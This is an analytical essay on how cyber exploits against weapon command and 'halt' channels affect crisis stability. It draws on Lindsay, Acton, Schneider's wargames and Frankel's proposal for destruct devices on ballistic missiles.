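People use the phrase "use it or lose it" both for the attacker's risk of losing the exploit and for the victim's risk of losing the force. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, including versions of both. In the "cyber effectiveness window", an attacker gradually loses access during a war because the fighting damages the systems it has entered and the enemy switches to modes the attacker has never seen. In the "damage limitation window", a state fears losing its ability to strike the other side's forces, so it strikes while its command system still works.

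Whether A should strike now or wait depends on how long its exploit will last. In the illustrative figures for the island dispute, when only A can halt B's weapons, A loses 20 by striking first with the exploit and 50 by striking first without it. Suppose A thinks B is about to attack with probability p, and will know for certain tomorrow, still in time to strike first. If the exploit is sure to last overnight, A should wait for any p below 1, because at worst it will lose 20 tomorrow instead of today. If the exploit will be gone by morning, the expected loss from waiting is 50p, so A should strike now if p is above 0.4. If the exploit has an even chance of lasting the night, the threshold is 0.57.

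A cautious state therefore becomes more patient if its exploit is likely to last, and hurries only if the exploit may soon stop working. In ordinary times, most exploits probably last long enough that the state has no need to hurry. If flaws last ten months on average, the estimate that Vignard cited, and have the same chance of disappearing each day, the chance of losing one during a 13-day crisis is only about 4%. But people search harder for flaws in a crisis. If the extra searching cuts the average life to ten days, the chance rises to about 73%. If an island government sensibly ordered an urgent security check of its halt channel and the neighbour heard about the order, the neighbour could have a reason to attack that night.

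Lindsay regards the cyber commitment problem as the only item on his list that could cause leaders to escalate through cost-benefit reasoning alone. The two windows could also do so, but only under further assumptions. Most of the other items depend on panic, confusion or error.

### Spying that looks like preparation

A state can also cause this kind of alarm without planning to disable anything. Acton is mainly concerned with *inadvertent escalation*, which results from operations or threats that nobody intended to be escalatory. He describes three new ways a nuclear state might wrongly conclude that its deterrent is under attack. It might mistake a spying tool for a weapon, malware that an opponent aimed at an ordinary military network might spread to a nuclear one, or the state might blame its opponent for something a third country did.

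Spying is hard to avoid because a state has a defensive reason to watch a rival's nuclear forces, which is to see whether they are preparing to fire. If the rival finds the malware, it has reason to worry even if it is sure that the intruder only wanted information, because that information could help guide a later strike. The rival also now knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it would rarely discover that its camouflage had failed unless somebody attacked the hidden weapons. Nor can it easily be sure that the intruder only wanted information, because analysts need time to work out what malware does, and a crisis may not allow them enough. Even a tool that can only spy reveals an opening that a more harmful tool could use.

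Acton gives an example from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

In the island case, the neighbour would want badly to monitor the headquarters that activates and halts the drones, since few other sources would warn of an attack so early. But its malware might sit on the same computers that send the stop order, and the island's engineers could not quickly tell whether the malware was meant to read messages or send false ones. The fastest way to protect the drones from a false order would be to disconnect their receivers, which would leave the island unable to call them off during the most dangerous days of the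 crisis. Acton does not discuss this case, but the reasoning is the same as in his warning about states that remove electronic locks from nuclear weapons because they fear hackers.

A state with fewer forces in reserve would probably react worse to an intrusion. Acton expects China or Russia to see an American intrusion as a threat to their ability to retaliate. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, so it would be less afraid of losing them, but it might still see an intrusion as the prelude to a nuclear attack.

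### Hubs, links and shared networks

How much an attacker can gain from one intrusion depends on the layout of the victim's network. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that most work on the subject has overlooked this. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, command posts and weapons, and the links between them. If it has many small nodes and several routes between them, it can lose a lot of nodes and keep working. If it has a few large hubs and few routes, it is efficient and easy to control, but losing a few hubs may bring it down. Schneider also asks whether nuclear and conventional forces share parts of the network, which she calls *entanglement*. Combining the two distinctions gives her four cases:

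| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared by nuclear and conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate networks** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker has the most reason to strike deliberately when he can predict what an intrusion will do. A few large hubs make wide and lasting effects more likely, and a separate nuclear network lets him know what he is hitting. If nuclear and conventional forces share a hub, a state fighting a conventional war may attack it for conventional reasons and unintentionally disable part of the enemy's nuclear system. If they share a dense web of small nodes, each node is a less tempting target, but the complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider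 illustrates these hypotheses with the design of modern nuclear forces but does not test them against past crises.

Nuclear command posts are Schneider's clearest example of a dangerous hub. They are few, they have few links, and orders flow one way. Governments accept this fragility because tight central control prevents a rogue officer from launching the weapons. She thinks command posts are among the hardest targets to enter, since an attacker would have to reach a cable on the enemy's own soil or intercept an encrypted radio or satellite link. She worries more about attacks on data, which are easier to carry out and could make operators distrust everything on their screens.

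A halt channel that can stop a whole force with one order needs a similar layout, with one central authority sending orders outwards. If the owner gives it dedicated links, as a careful engineer might, it belongs in the bottom left of the table, where the incentive for deliberate attack is strongest. This placement is an inference, since Schneider writes about nuclear use and does not discuss halt channels. Sending the stop order over the force's ordinary radio links would move the channel up a row. An enemy who jammed those links just to hinder a patrol might then halt every drone designed to stop when it loses contact, and the island would probably think an invasion had begun.

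Adding routes helps if the main danger is jamming but makes things worse if it is forgery, so it solves the problem less neatly than the table suggests. Network theory explains what happens when a network loses nodes, but an enemy who forges a stop order leaves the network intact and uses it. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of seizing any one route, and a stop order arriving by any route is enough to halt the weapons. With three independent routes instead of one, the chance that he can cut off all contact falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the chance that he can forge an order rises from 10% to 27%. Dividing the channel so that several routes must agree makes forgery harder, but it also makes a genuine order easier to block.

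None of this helps if every weapon contains the same flawed receiver. Schneider thinks corrupting the supply chain for a shared component, such as a semiconductor, would take years, but a state that had done this might feel confident enough to risk a first strike.

### Do cyber operations escalate crises?

Many people who study cyber operations think fears like these are exaggerated, partly because they consider exploits poor weapons. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Borghard and Lonergan asked why cyber escalation had not yet happened if the risk was so severe. They answered partly that a state may not have a suitable exploit when it wants to retaliate, and that it cannot be sure what an exploit will do even if it has one.

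In *A cyber SIOP?* (2017), Long asks what a cyber equivalent of the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war, would require. A nuclear planner needs to know where a target is and how well protected it is, and can use the same weapon against many targets. A cyber planner's malware may be useless against any system but the one it was written for, and the planner usually has to get it into that system before the crisis begins. If the target is a well-defended military system, the attacker may have to spend far more than the defender. Long cites news reports that American officials considered cyber operations against air defences in 2011, for the Libyan air campaign and for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. They decided against using them, partly because the preparations would have taken too long and they had other ways to deal with the defences.

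Lindsay agrees about the difficulty and stresses that all 21 of his scenarios are very unlikely. This is a serious objection to the argument about halt channels because it concerns how reliable an exploit would be. In the bargaining example, two states that can halt each other's weapons can still reach a peaceful settlement as long as their exploits work no more than a quarter of the time.

However, the attacker acts on how reliable he believes the exploit to be, and Lindsay lists overconfidence as one route to escalation. Some targets are also much easier to study than others. Long says it would be "trivially easy" for the United States to study the export version of the Russian S-300 air defence missile, because Greece, a NATO ally, owns some. An enemy could probably get hold of a cheap drone even more easily, by buying one or picking one up after a crash.

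The other argument is empirical. Schneider reviews research on large collections of cyber incidents, cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments, and reports that it does not link cyber operations to more violent crises. Some of the researchers think the operations might even calm a crisis. They suggest that the physical effects are usually small and short-lived, that people react less emotionally to hacking than to more visible uses of force, and that states hold back because they depend on the same networks. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that decades of research show digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation.

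Much of this evidence comes from outside crises, which scholars define as situations with high stakes, time pressure and a raised chance of war (Fischerkeller, 2021). In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller examined the dataset behind a well-known finding by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness that cyber operations between rival states do not correlate with escalation to crisis or war. None of the disputes in the dataset included a crisis, whereas a study of militarised disputes found that 23% of them did. The finding therefore concerns everyday spying and sabotage between rivals.

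Jensen and Valeriano also ran simulations that did put participants in a crisis. But as Fischerkeller explains, the researchers first asked participants whether they wanted to escalate, respond in proportion or de-escalate, then offered them options already labelled in those terms. At most, this shows that people who want to de-escalate prefer cyber options, not that the other side would de-escalate in response. Jensen and Valeriano conceded that they did not know how an opponent would see such moves. Fischerkeller adds that, when he was writing in December 2021, nobody had experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Later crises could have changed this.

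Fischerkeller expects cyber operations in a crisis to make unintended escalation more likely, but his case is also mostly deductive. Part of it applies to halting an enemy's drones for an hour as a bloodless warning. Some strategists favour reversible attacks because they give the opponent a way to back down. Fischerkeller, drawing on Schelling, replies that the advantage in a crisis usually goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A reversible attack may suggest that the attacker is looking for a way out too. The warning would also show the island that its halt channel had a flaw. But the island's government, having just watched its whole coastal force stop, might be too frightened to care how committed the neighbour was.

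*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) treats a crisis between the United States and China as the most likely setting for any new escalation risk from cyber capabilities. If these capabilities create their own reasons to use force, both countries would be more likely to act on those reasons in a crisis than in calmer times. The absence of escalation in calmer times is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

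The sceptics' argument about difficulty is therefore stronger than their argument from past incidents. Most of the incidents they have counted were not used to begin a physical attack, the only purpose for which a halt channel is worth triggering. Observing whether people who hold an exploit use it in a crisis would give more direct evidence, but researchers have had to simulate that situation, in one case with 580 players.

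## What wargames show about players who can disable the other side

The game with 580 players comes close to testing the argument. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave some teams an exploit that could stop a nuclear-armed rival from launching its weapons. They told other teams that the rival had such an exploit against them. All teams faced the same two crises.

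The wargames tested three predictions. If fear causes escalation, vulnerable teams should use nuclear weapons early, before the rival disables them. If uncertainty makes people cautious, those teams should hold back. If the danger comes from confidence in a new weapon, the teams holding the exploit should be the aggressive ones. The prediction about fear is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of attack. The argument about halt channels holds only if fear or confidence makes people more willing to attack.

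### How the game worked

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and defence minister. The rival, "Other State", had a comparable economy and military, and both countries could deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a semi-autonomous region of Our State, claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State has invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and begun to consider using them first. The teams ticked their responses on a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan, and each player then filled in a survey. The two crises took about three hours in total.

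Schneider and her colleagues ran the sessions between May 2018 and May 2020, at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and held the final one online. About 71% of the players were American. More than half described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and roughly one in six had expertise in nuclear policy or technology. The first crisis was played by 115 teams and the second by 97, because some sessions stopped after the first.

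The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with the exploit were told that it was highly likely to work and that it "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" for an unknown length of time. They were also told that the rival would probably be unable to trace it at first and that nobody knew how long the access would last. Vulnerable teams read almost the same description with the roles reversed, and a warning that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

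The exploit is close to a triggered halt, since it disables weapons without destroying them and may wear off or disappear. Schneider and colleagues made it stronger than they thought likely, so that if it had no effect on the players, its weakness could not be the reason. They note that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised nuclear command system with very little redundancy. Such a system may be a worst case for nuclear forces, but a drone force that one headquarters can halt with a single order has roughly the same design.

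### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions while they mobilised and strengthened their defences, and almost a quarter of the plans contained the words "status quo". The second crisis was much more violent. About 82 of the 97 teams planned air attacks and about 76 planned attacks at sea, but only about 36 planned to invade in return. About 79 put their nuclear forces on alert.

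The table compares the groups. The counts come from converting published percentages into teams, so some may be off by one.

| Teams given | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 11 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 20 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 24 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
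| Vulnerability only | 8 of 30 | had none | had none | 0 of 23 |
| Neither | 8 of 28 | had none | had none | 0 of 24 |

In the first crisis, 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, compared with 16 of the 58 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second crisis, all eight nuclear attacks came from teams with an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 270. (Schneider and colleagues also put nuclear use at 9% of all teams, which would be nine teams, so one of their figures is probably slightly wrong.) Five of the eight teams had only the exploit and three had both, a difference too small to mean much.

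Teams' use of the exploit matters more for the halt channel than their use of nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, when Other State had seized a region but not yet launched a full invasion, 19 of the 57 teams that could disable its nuclear forces did so. Teams that were themselves vulnerable used the exploit about half as often as the others, and some of their players said the vulnerability had restrained them. This looks like a form of deterrence, though the numbers are small. By the second crisis this restraint had disappeared, and nearly every team with an exploit used it.

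The players did not know how long their access would last, yet 15 of the 27 exploit-only teams did not use the exploit in the first crisis. Many of the teams that held back said they were saving it for later, and others feared nuclear retaliation. An exploit that might expire did not, by itself, hurry most of them into using it while the crisis was still fairly mild. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a cautious state hurries only if it expects to lose its access soon. (Some players may also have guessed that a second round was coming.)

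The written plans show how the players wanted to use the exploit. In the second crisis, 43 teams explicitly discussed attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned other attacks without it. So 19 of the 23 teams that planned other attacks wanted to disable the command system as part of the same operation. Like the neighbour in the island case, one exploit-only team planned to disable the command system, destroy the weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and make Other State surrender.

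The 19 plans do not prove that having an exploit made anyone want a physical attack, because a team that had already decided to bomb the missiles would also want to disable their command system. Random assignment gives better evidence, and Schneider and colleagues report that teams given only an exploit were more likely to choose air or naval strikes against nuclear forces. None of the four teams that planned such attacks without a cyberattack had been given an exploit.

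### Confidence and fear

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the danger came from overconfidence in the exploit. Players who had one tended to assume it would work, while players who faced one sometimes assumed they could deal with it. Several vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although the researchers had told them that nobody knew how. About 15 of the 47 teams without an exploit included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in their second plan, even though they had been told they had no access to that system. Many of these teams made the attack central to their plan.

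This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it has some weaknesses. Every team's response form listed a cyberattack on nuclear command among its 16 actions, which may have given some players the idea. The two descriptions of the exploit also differed. Its holders were told that it would probably succeed, while the vulnerable teams read an intelligence report saying that Other State *assessed* that it would probably succeed. A rival's opinion of its own weapon, obtained through spies, deserves more doubt than a briefing from one's own side, so some of the apparent overconfidence may have been careful reading. Nobody worked out what the attacks would have achieved, so the game shows that players were confident but not that their confidence was misplaced.

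The finding agrees with other research. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrated cyber capabilities and underrated cyber vulnerabilities, and earlier wargames in which overconfidence did more than fear to start wars.

Fear had much less effect on nuclear use. No team's plan gave its cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players with a vulnerability and no exploit, about 60% said after the first crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained in nuclear matters, and 48% said so after the second. Some were more restrained because they thought their weapons might no longer work, and one reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". A rival that knew of these doubts could demand more from them, much as the state with the exploit gets better terms in the bargaining example.

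The evidence for restraint comes mainly from what the players said about themselves. Teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, so the vulnerable teams could not have used them less. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare panic. Even if one in ten vulnerable governments would strike out of fear, which would be an alarming rate, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no nuclear attacks among 23 teams.

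Fear did seem to affect teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. Many felt pressure to use the exploit because of their own weakness. One wrote that it had to assume its nuclear command was compromised, and would therefore attack Other State's to "buy time in preventing nuclear attack". It disabled its rival for fear of being disabled or attacked, as the argument about halt channels predicts. But teams with only an exploit used it nearly as often in the second crisis, so any extra pressure from fear made little difference to the totals.

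The game supports the simple idea that a state with an exploit becomes more willing to attack. It does not support either of these predictions from the illustrative model of the island dispute: that a state that can be halted becomes more willing to attack even if it cannot halt its rival, or that the danger is greatest when each state can halt the other.

Nuclear use is a poor measure of the island generals' fear, though, because the players objected to it so strongly. One team called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and one player who pushed for it reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state. The generals would be deciding whether to send out drones and boats, which carries no comparable taboo. Schneider and colleagues compare their four groups on nuclear alert, nuclear attack and cyberattacks on nuclear command. Those comparisons don't show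 whether vulnerable teams were quicker to order ordinary air strikes, which would be closer to what the island might do.

The taboo also did not extend to disabling the other side's nuclear forces. Many players said they used the exploit partly because it seemed less escalatory than the alternatives, and many teams thought Other State might not trace it. This is worrying for halt channels, because a leader who would refuse to fire first may see no great harm in only stopping the other side's weapons, even when the plan is to bomb them an hour later.

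Work like this changed Schneider's mind. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she said she had expected cyber operations to lead to war mainly through uncertainty. In her games, uncertainty confused people, made them anxious and slowed them down, while cyber capabilities gave them confidence. She now worries more about centralised networks, because they give an attacker that confidence. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, she adds that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when a cyber vulnerability might be the cause. If that holds in a real crisis, an island officer whose drones stopped responding would be more likely to wait than Acton's argument about suspicion suggests.

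### Handing the launch decision to officers or machines

The vulnerable teams were cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some still loosened control over them. According to Schneider and colleagues, many turned to predelegation, or even to automated launch, so that a cyberattack on the command system could not prevent retaliation. One vulnerability-only team wrote that it would protect its command system by moving it "to an autonomous level". Another team proposed "dead hand" orders, under which the forces would retaliate without a new command from the leadership.

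Neither predelegation nor automation was among the 16 actions on the form, so the evidence comes from what teams chose to write in their plans. Schneider and colleagues give no count, so it is unclear whether the vulnerable teams proposed these options at a much higher rate than the rest. But players who raise an option unprompted are probably more serious about it than players who tick a box.

These teams had the same problem as the island generals who want no stop mechanism. An enemy could use the central command to keep their weapons from working, so they arranged for the weapons to work without it. A team that predelegates or automates a launch no longer has to order it when the time comes, but a force without a stop mechanism can't be told to stop fighting.

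Several teams wanted the other side to know about their predelegation. One of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability predelegated nuclear use in the first crisis and planned to tell Other State. This makes sense as a way to reduce the reward for an attack, because a rival that believes the weapons will fire anyway has much less reason to disable their command system. But the rival may doubt the claim, because a government in a crisis has a strong reason to say that its weapons no longer depend on headquarters, whether or not that is true.

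The same team's orders show how dangerous the remedy can be. Its commanders were to launch a nuclear retaliation after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Even if Other State had meant only to disable the weapons for a few hours without killing anyone, it would have received a nuclear strike in reply. The commanders might also have mistaken a communications fault for an attack, as Acton warned. The island would run similar risks if it programmed its drones to attack the neighbour's fleet whenever they received a stop order that looked forged, because a false order meant to keep the island from fighting would then start the war.

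The players faced no consequences for this choice in the game. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier research which found that nuclear alerts and automated decisions raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear use, but a team that had only written a plan could not have an accident. Officials who would have to live with the automated weapons for years might be more reluctant, but they would also be under more pressure than players in an afternoon's exercise. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

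One player suggested both more autonomy and a less drastic response, making nuclear command less digital by returning to analogue equipment. Analogue equipment would make the channel harder to hack without giving up control of the weapons. This would be difficult to do with a drone, which itself runs on software.

### What a closer test would need

The game had no live opponent. Each team made one move in each crisis, and nothing it did in the first affected the second. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so that they could compare many teams under the same conditions. They worried that players with a single move would behave recklessly, but were partly reassured that many plans included conditions such as "if Other State does this, we will do that". The design still left out much of what could go wrong with a halt, such as an exploit that fails, a disabled force that recovers early,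 or a rival that notices an intrusion and changes its plans. A team that had seen its exploit fail once might have been less confident the second time.

The two states were also equally strong, unlike the island and its neighbour. At least 40% of players said they would have done more in cyberspace against a stronger rival, and at least 40% said the same about a weaker one. They were guessing about a game they had not played, but their answers give no reason to think that an unequal contest would be calmer.

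The players also knew far more about their position than real leaders would, because they learned from a handout whether an exploit or a vulnerability existed. In her interview, Schneider recalls that as a junior officer in South Korea she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. The first time something appeared to move south, a more experienced colleague explained that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day. Many more sensors are in use today, and she doubts that she could judge them as well as her colleague did. She thinks she would end up believing either everything or nothing. Players who had to work out for themselves whether their weapons had been tampered with might be more afraid than the players in this game were, or just more hesitant.

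Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* took up some of these questions in a later series of games, which gave teams of three to five players two moves instead of one. Some sessions varied the structure of the early-warning network, and others varied the cyber vulnerabilities of the nuclear platforms. The Hoover Institution's archive entry describes the design but gives no results. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to support experimental wargames on how AI affects nuclear decisions, and mentions a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command systems.

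A wargame about halt channels would need players to command an automated force and decide before the crisis whether it should have a stop mechanism. Teams that kept one would risk the enemy triggering it, while teams that removed it would need to face a real chance of a drone attacking the wrong ship with no way to call it back. Schneider's players never had to weigh those two dangers, but the designers of American nuclear missiles did.

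## Why American nuclear missiles cannot be recalled or destroyed in flight

The American military can destroy its own missiles in flight during tests. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the government picks four Minuteman III intercontinental missiles at random from its stockpile each year and fires them to check that the old design still works. If a test missile strays off course, a safety officer can blow it up using a system called command destruct. SpaceWar reported that one Minuteman III test ended in mid-flight after an "anomaly".

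The Minutemen that stay in their silos carry no such device. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes its explanation from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*. Test missiles usually had explosives on the airframe that an officer could set off by remote control. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in mid-flight. SAC had the same worry as the island's generals.

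General Thomas Power, an early commander of SAC, gave a similar reason. He objected to a device that "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon, which seems to mean that anyone who knew the code could disable a working missile. Allen and Levin quote this from Schlosser as a remark about recall and self-destruct mechanisms, but Power may have been talking about coded locks on nuclear weapons. He opposed those too, and his objection fits them at least as well.

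SAC may have rejected the device without ever estimating how large the danger was. The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors for official studies of the idea, and asked former officials who would have known of one. He found none, though a classified study may exist.

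SAC did accept a recall for its bombers. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower approved SAC's proposal for "Positive Control" in 1958. Armed bombers would fly to "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and circle there until they received an order to attack or go home. An enemy could have tried to forge the order to go home, but a bomber has a crew who can question a strange message. A missile has nobody aboard and reaches its target in about half an hour. A study for the National Security Council, published by the National Security Archive (2019), counted recall as an important advantage of bombers. The study also expressed doubt that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone.

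### The 1971 accidents agreement

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a war. Article 2 of the agreement requires the country that owns the weapon to immediately make "every effort" to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. Frankel thought this remarkable because the United States had built nothing that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, and he saw no other way to stop one. He also found that many American arms control negotiators had forgotten the clause or paid it little attention.

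The text does not clearly oblige anyone to build a destruct device. A promise to make every effort could mean every effort with existing equipment, and the clause also covers accidents where command destruct would not help, such as the crash of a bomber carrying bombs. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later described it as an obligation to make "every feasible effort" to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and the Air Force could hardly say that destroying a missile by radio was not feasible.

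### How Frankel's system would work

Frankel's system would have to detect the launch, alert a control centre, let someone decide whether to destroy the missile, send the destruct order, and inform the country in the missile's path. American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, could detect American launches as well as Soviet ones. Radars and sensors at the missile fields could also report a launch. A cruise missile gives off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so Frankel would have it carry a small transmitter to report its launch. Because the missile flies for hours, the transmitter could delay its signal until the signal no longer revealed the launch position.

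The leaders who may order a launch would also decide whether to destroy a missile, since only they can say what they authorised. If they delegated the power to launch, they would have to delegate the power to destroy to the same level. Further down the chain of command, separate people would carry out the launch and destroy orders.

The destruct order would go by satellite, because the missile soon passes beyond the horizon of any transmitter in the United States. Frankel calculates that a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 42,000 km from the centre of the Earth, would need to transmit only about 12 watts for a receiver on the warhead to pick up the signal at 100 times the strength of its own background noise. The satellite could send 50 different codes, six times each, in ten minutes. A satellite 2,000 km above the ground would need a twenty-fifth of the power.

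The simplest method would be to destroy the missile while its engines were still burning, using the same explosives as in a test. But the engines burn for only about five minutes, and the decision could take longer, so Frankel also wants a way to destroy the warhead in mid-course, far above the Earth. A command to disarm the warhead would be cheapest, but the country in its path couldn't tell whether it had worked. That country's radar could detect an ordinary explosion, but an attacker might stage one that left the warhead intact and on course. A deliberately inefficient nuclear explosion, with a very low yield, would prove that the weapon had been destroyed, because a satellite could detect its X-rays.

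The proof matters because the enemy may be deciding at that moment whether to fire back. The island only has to stop its own drones, but a nuclear state has to stop its missile and convince the enemy that it has done so.

Frankel's design has another safety advantage over a halt channel that stops weapons when they lose contact. A missile with a destruct device keeps flying unless it receives the code, so an enemy cannot stop it by jamming the satellite or bombing the transmitter. To use the device against its owner, the enemy would have to send the correct code. If the launch was a mistake, the enemy will want the owner's signal to get through.

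### Guessing the code and stealing it

Frankel's destruct code is a random 32-bit number, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer could broadcast all of them within seconds, so the missile has to limit the number of tries. If it allows 100, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 43 million. Even an enemy who made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles, all with different codes, would have only about a 1 in 43,000 chance of destroying any of them. Breaking an earlier code would not help the enemy guess a later one, because each code is chosen at random.

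The owner has to change the code from time to time in case a spy has learned it, and the missile has to send the new code to the control centre. Frankel would protect it with a *one-time pad*, a second random number that both ends hold and use only once. Suppose the new code is 011010 and the pad is 110110. The missile compares them bit by bit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. To an eavesdropper without the pad, this is just another random number. The control centre compares it with its own copy of the pad by the same rule and recovers 011010.

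Espionage is the main danger in Frankel's analysis, because someone inside the control centre could copy the codes however hard they are to guess. Frankel can calculate the odds of a lucky guess, but not the odds that an officer will sell secrets. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk."

Frankel would limit the damage a spy could do by keeping the codes in several places. Suppose ten centres each hold the codes for a different 100 of the 1,000 missiles, and each centre has a 5% chance of having a spy. The chance of a spy in at least one centre rises to about 40%, and on average the enemy still learns 5% of the codes. But he has almost no chance of learning them all, whereas a single centre holding every code would give him a 5% chance of stopping the whole force. Ten centres are much safer because the missiles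 he cannot stop are the ones that deter him.

The owner could also split each code into pieces so that, for example, any two centres out of three could put it together. This would reduce the risk, as in the earlier example of a channel with three routes, each of which the enemy had a 10% chance of seizing. If any two routes must agree, he has a 2.8% chance of being able to forge an order and the same chance of being able to block one, compared with 10% for each with a single route. This assumes that the routes fail independently and that the receivers are sound.

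### Switching the destruct device off

To give the president the assurance that Bundy described, Frankel adds a *disable code*. The destruct device would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, they would send the disable code, and the missile would then ignore the destruct code, no matter who sent it. Nobody could switch the device back on remotely.

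This works well if the enemy strikes first and the victim's leaders survive. As long as the device acts only in flight, an enemy with stolen codes cannot disarm missiles in their silos the way the island's neighbour could halt its drones. The enemy has to attack first and then try to destroy the retaliating missiles in the air. The victim can send the disable code with the launch order, making the stolen codes useless before the first missile leaves.

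The protection may fail if the attack kills the leaders. Frankel suggests that leaders could keep the disable codes to themselves even after giving lower commanders the power to launch, so that someone could still destroy a missile that a subordinate had fired through a misunderstanding. However, if an enemy destroyed the capital, the remaining commanders could fire their missiles but not protect them. Giving those commanders the disable codes would solve this problem, but a commander who misread the situation could then make his mistake irreversible, so the disable codes would pose the same always/never dilemma as the launch codes.

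Sending the disable code early could also be dangerous. Frankel would let leaders send it before the launch order if they had already decided to attack some hours later, and an enemy who noticed would have those hours to strike. In the illustrative figures for the island dispute, an enemy with a usable exploit attacks if he puts the chance of being attacked above 33%. The disable code takes away his exploit, which raises the threshold to 83%, but it may also convince him that an attack is certain. If the owner often switched the devices off as a precaution, the enemy would have less reason for alarm, but the owner would be unable to destroy a stray missile during a crisis, when Frankel thinks an unauthorised launch is more likely. It seems better to send the disable code and the launch order together.

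The disable code would be much less useful to the island. A state that has committed itself to all-out nuclear war has little further need to stop its missiles, but an owner of drones would still want to be able to stop them to correct mistaken attacks and observe a ceasefire. The island therefore could not safely give up its stop mechanism for good at any point in the war.

Frankel also points out that each superpower would gain if the other installed destruct devices, because the other's missiles would land on it. He proposes that they share the satellites and the cost, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package. This is close to Schelling's advice to buy your partner a padlock. But a Soviet general who heard Americans recommending destruct devices for Soviet missiles might have wondered whether they wanted only protection from accidents or also a way to stop a Soviet attack.

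### Firing first and deciding later

A destruct device might also make leaders more willing to launch. *Launch on warning* means launching missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Its supporters hope to deter an attack on the silos by making it likely that the silos will be empty. Frankel says an enemy may not believe the threat, because leaders would have only a few minutes to decide. If they could destroy their missiles in flight, they would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real, which would make the threat more credible. He acknowledges that a president might use the device to play chicken with nuclear weapons, but thinks this unlikely given the history of the previous 40 years.

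Warnings of attack were unreliable. According to the National Security Archive, a White House analyst reported in the early Nixon years that half the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false. In November 1979 the American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. By then the American war plan included an option to launch under attack, but William Odom, a White House military aide, argued that the warning systems were not good enough to support it.

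A destruct device would have to be far more reliable to cancel a large attack than to stop a single stray missile. A device that worked 99% of the time would almost certainly destroy one missile fired by accident. But if a president fired 100 missiles on a false warning and then changed his mind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. Even with a device that worked 99.9% of the time, the chance would be nearly 10%. The other side would also have seen the missiles take off, and might have fired back before the president changed his mind.

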